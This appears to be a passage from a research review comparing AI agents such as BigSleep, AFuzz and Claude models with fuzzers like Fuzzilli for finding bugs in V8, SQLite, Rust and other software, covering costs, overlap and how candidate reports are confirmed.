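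Fuzzilli's total fell most at the next step. When two of its inputs trigger the same bug in slightly different ways, the reporting system may file two reports. Groß describes a report that the system opened and closed on the same day without any developer touching it, most likely because a fix for another report had also fixed this bug. A report therefore counted as an actionable vulnerability only if at least one fix referred to it and it was not marked as a duplicate or as intended behavior.

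The final difference could easily be due to chance. If each of the 82 vulnerabilities had been equally likely to go to either tool, a split at least as uneven as 45 to 37 would occur more than 40% of the time. Under the rule about duplicates, a vulnerability that both tools reported may also count for only one of them, perhaps the one that reported it first. That would favour Fuzzilli, which receives new code sooner.

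Groß estimates that the tools' finds overlap by 25%, based on the bugs both reported during the six months. A second estimate, of roughly 60%, comes from dedicated experiments on which vulnerabilities reported since 2023 both tools could have found. Groß says the first method tends to underestimate the overlap. One likely reason is that developers fix a bug once either tool reports it, so the other tool can no longer find it.

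Even the higher estimate leaves many vulnerabilities that only one of the tools could find, and Groß recommends using both. Some of the difference may come from timing faults, which appear only when parallel tasks run in a certain order. In a 2023 talk, Groß and Smith listed these among the bugs that were still hard to find by fuzzing.

Google can't yet say whether BigSleep or the fuzzing system finds a vulnerability more cheaply. Engineers have worked to make the fuzzing system efficient but have not done the same for BigSleep, so a cost comparison now would partly measure that difference in effort. Nobody has tuned either tool for the lowest cost per bug.

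V8 is close to the best case for fuzzing, because Google has fuzzed it heavily for years with a tool built for JavaScript engines. Matching the fuzzer on V8 is therefore a better result for the agent than matching one on a project that has only a general-purpose fuzzer. The 2024 team expected a fuzzer like Fuzzilli to do at least as well as BigSleep, but two years later it is no longer clear that it does. Groß leaves other programs and other fuzzers to future work.

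### From an old bug to a new one

In Park and Yun (2026), in *Agentic Fuzzing*, two researchers at the Korean university KAIST describe a system called AFuzz that, despite its name, contains no fuzzer. It starts from a reference bug, a past bug with a public report, and looks for the same mistake elsewhere. The work goes through four agents:

1. The first reads the report, the discussion and the patch, and describes step by step how the bug worked.
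2. The second searches the program for places that might rest on the same false assumption. For each one it writes down a hypothesis about what could go wrong.
3. The third writes test programs for a hypothesis, runs them, and revises them if nothing happens.
4. The fourth runs any successful test again, checks that it doesn't depend on switching off a security feature, and writes a report.

BigSleep found one of the reference bugs, in a V8 compiler that stored a count in 16 bits, so counts above 65,535 lost their upper bits. AFuzz found the same mistake in a different V8 compiler. Triggering the old bug took a JavaScript program and triggering the new one took a WebAssembly program, so a fuzzer mutating the old test would have had almost no chance of producing the new test. A search for similar code would also have struggled, because the two compilers store the count in different ways.

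AFuzz needs its own kind of feedback to avoid repeating itself. It records each place it has examined together with the hypothesis it tested there. If a new hypothesis concerns nearby lines, a cheaper model decides whether it is really the same idea. AFuzz also tries to choose reference bugs that differ from those it has already used. It turns the analysis of each bug into a vector, so that similar bugs lie close together, and picks the next one to make the determinant of the matrix of similarities as large as possible. For two bugs with similarity c, the determinant is

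1 − c²,

which is zero for two identical bugs and one for two unrelated bugs. This did reduce repetition. In runs on 100 reference bugs, 94% of the hypotheses were new, compared with 91% when AFuzz chose the bugs at random and 80% when it took the newest first. But it found three bugs this way and six with random choice, numbers too small to favour either.

In early 2026, Park and Yun ran AFuzz with Claude Opus 4.6 for about a month on roughly 750 of the 3,146 past V8 bugs they had collected. It found 40 bugs, including three duplicates. By the time the paper appeared, V8's developers had fixed 28 and confirmed two more, and Google had paid $35,000 in rewards for four of the bugs. Six of the 40 appear only when an experimental feature is switched on.

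Many of the 40 bugs make V8 give a wrong answer instead of crashing. One is the rounding mistake described earlier, which is in V8's code for two less common processor types. AFuzz also found a similar rounding mistake in JavaScriptCore, the engine in Apple's Safari browser. It found 14 bugs in JavaScriptCore and five, including one duplicate, in Firefox's engine, SpiderMonkey, using 100 old V8 bugs for each engine.

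### What AFuzz costs and what it needs

Park and Yun also tried simpler designs, including a single agent that did all the work. The figures below are for the model's high-effort setting.

| Design | Bugs found from 100 reference bugs | Cost | Cost per bug found | Bugs found for about $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four agents | 9 | $2,846 | $316 | 3 |
| Three agents | 3 | $1,583 | $528 | 3 |
| One agent | 8 | $1,189 | $149 | 8 |

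The single agent found almost as many of the same reference bugs at less than half the cost, because it divided up the work by itself. Park and Yun warn that a design that helps one model may no longer help after the next update.

Each row shows one run, and a repeat could give quite different results. The two researchers took 21 bugs that AFuzz had found in these tests and ran it five more times on the reference bugs that had led to them. At high effort, the four-agent version found 15 of the 21 again at least once, but it succeeded in only 32 of 105 attempts. A reference bug that yields nothing in one run may therefore yield a bug in a later one, but trying again means paying for another full run.

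The old bugs also appear to matter. When Park and Yun told the agents to search V8 without them, three runs of about $1,000 each found two bugs in total, while three runs with old bugs found nine. Without the old bugs, the agents searched too broadly and kept returning to the same ideas. This weakens the argument that an agent can decide for itself what to investigate, at least for Opus 4.6 in a program as large as V8. AFuzz has little to start from when software has few detailed public bug reports. Public entries for Windows kernel bugs are only short descriptions, so Park and Yun had to write the starting material by hand.

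To show that fuzzing would not have found these bugs, Park and Yun ran Fuzzilli for 72 hours. It covered 17.85% of V8's code and found nothing. But by Groß's count, Google's whole fleet of Fuzzilli machines averaged one actionable vulnerability every five days, so finding none in three days on a much smaller setup would be unsurprising. Better evidence is that the bugs had survived Google's own fuzzing, although V8's fuzzers had found one of the three duplicates a day before AFuzz's report. A developer still thanked Park and Yun for that report, because the fuzzers' report had come without an explanation.

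### Bugs that no detector reports

A wrong answer is one example of a logic bug, in which a program breaks a rule it should follow, called an invariant. Often nobody has written the invariant down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using a model to look for logic bugs. (An oracle here is anything that distinguishes a failure from a normal run, such as a bug detector.) One of the four was fuzzing with a model's help, and the simplest methods worked best.

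*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an experiment on 21 logic bugs that had become public between 2016 and 2026: nine from SQLite, eight from an image library and four from two compression libraries. The researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code from before each bug was fixed and asked for inputs that would expose the bug. They supplied the invariant in informed trials but left the model to work it out from the code in blind trials.

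| Method | Bugs found, blind | Bugs found, informed |
|---|---|---|
| An agent reviews the code | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| The model tries to prove the code correct | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Symbolic execution directed by the model | 0 of 21 | 2 of 21 |
| Fuzzing with the model's help | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |

The proofs were informal arguments that a computer couldn't check. When the model can't complete one, the step where it gets stuck may show where the bug is. In the informed trials of symbolic execution, the model spotted 13 bugs while reading the source code, but the tool confirmed only two of them.

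The researchers confirmed that the model's input triggered the bug by running it on the program before and after the repair and looking for a difference in the output or return value. This check is reliable and needs no bug detector, but it works only for bugs that have already been repaired. It also doesn't prove that the model understood the bug. The model could submit up to 1,000 inputs in each of three runs per bug, so it could occasionally have triggered one by luck.

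The scoring probably put fuzzing at a disadvantage. A fuzzer can run 1,000 inputs in less than a second, and the researchers compared the two versions of the program only after each run had ended. To pick out inputs worth submitting, the fuzzer would have needed its own check for a broken invariant. In the blind trials, the model had to guess what to check. But in the informed trials it was given the invariant and fuzzing still found only one bug, so missing information can't be the whole explanation. Either the model's checks failed to express the invariant, or the fuzzer rarely produced an input that broke it.

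The 21 bugs are, by design, of a type that fuzzers handle badly. The result therefore doesn't apply to memory errors in C, or to the Java vulnerabilities in Gondar's benchmark, for which detectors exist. Fuzzers can also come to handle more types of bug, because once somebody writes an invariant as a detector, a fuzzer can test it millions of times. *How To Fuzz for Logic Bugs?* (Drescher, 2026) takes this approach to flaws in site isolation, the browser feature that keeps websites separate. Detectors for path traversal and remote lookups already let fuzzers test for those flaws in Java.

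Agents' results on the 21 bugs have improved quickly with newer models. In blind code review, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Claude Opus 4.5 found five, Mythos 5 found 11 and Mythos 5.2 found 15. The bugs were public, so newer models may have been trained on text about more of them. The researchers checked for this by asking each model about the bugs without showing it the code. Prior knowledge of the bugs can't easily explain the gap between the four methods, though, because all four used Mythos 5.

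### New logic bugs, and who confirms them

Agents have also found previously unknown logic bugs. Faisal (2026), in *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*, reports that code review found a flaw in macOS that let a program gain extra privileges, and another in Caliptra, an open-source security component for chips. Attempts at proofs exposed more than 100 bugs in the part of the Linux kernel that checks small programs before running them, and several dozen in the compiler for Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors.

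A formal proof, which a computer can check, covers every input that its assumptions allow, whereas a fuzzer tests only the inputs it runs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. In the process, Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

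A new logic bug has no repaired version to compare with, but a detector can sometimes still confirm it. One of the Rust bugs made the compiler wrongly accept a program that read memory it had already released, and a Rust memory checker reported the error when the program ran. In other cases, a person has to decide what the software was supposed to do. Nicholas Carlini, one of the Anthropic researchers, got experienced Rust developers to check the memory bug before he filed it, and he held back a batch of other bugs until someone could check those too. The benchmark runs alone produced 316 bugs besides the 21 that the researchers were looking for. Of the 316, 189 were already known or fixed, and Anthropic is reporting the other 127.

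Agents find candidate vulnerabilities faster than this checking can be done. *Claude狂挖3.8万个漏洞，竟然管挖不管埋？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, cites figures from VulnCheck, a security company that tracks Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding flaws in important software. By early November 2026, VulnCheck had counted 37,966 candidates, of which public records marked 217 as fixed. Public records probably lag behind the repairs, since projects often keep a flaw secret for a while. The article also gives a smaller share of valid reports than Anthropic's scan did. The curl project had published 34 of its reports, and its maintainers judged that 19 of these were not security vulnerabilities.

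A fuzzer's report includes an input that triggers a failure, but an agent's test for a logic bug may show only what the program does, so a person still has to confirm that the behavior is wrong.

### With and without the fuzzer

None of these studies tests a combined system with its fuzzer removed. On V8, BigSleep and Fuzzilli worked separately, so the record can't show whether they would have found more by exchanging inputs, as Gondar's agents and Jazzer do. Park and Yun note that Google has not published BigSleep's design, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell what its success depends on.

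None of the studies repeats Gondar's ablation with a model from late 2026. The simple agent in the original experiments worked without a fuzzer, but on a tiny budget. A current model with a few thousand dollars might trigger most of the benchmark's vulnerabilities without a fuzzer. Measuring what Jazzer still adds would require running the same model on the same budget with and without it, enough times to rule out luck. The FuzzingBrain V2 ablations come closest to such a test. In them, the fuzzer that ran and mutated the agents' inputs mattered far more than the one in the background.

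A stronger model may also be better at using a fuzzer. In *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?*, Luu asked agents to write a program for the Zstandard compression format from its specification. Luu compared 26 sets of instructions about testing, one of which told the agents to use fuzzing. When told to fuzz, GPT-5.6 Sol mostly generated random inputs that repeatedly ran the same code. In *Test and verification technique effectiveness with GPT-6 Astra*, Luu repeated the test with that newer model, which fuzzed in a more structured way, reached more of the code and found nontrivial bugs. Luu couldn't tell whether this made the finished programs more correct, because they passed all the tests nearly every time under almost every set of instructions.
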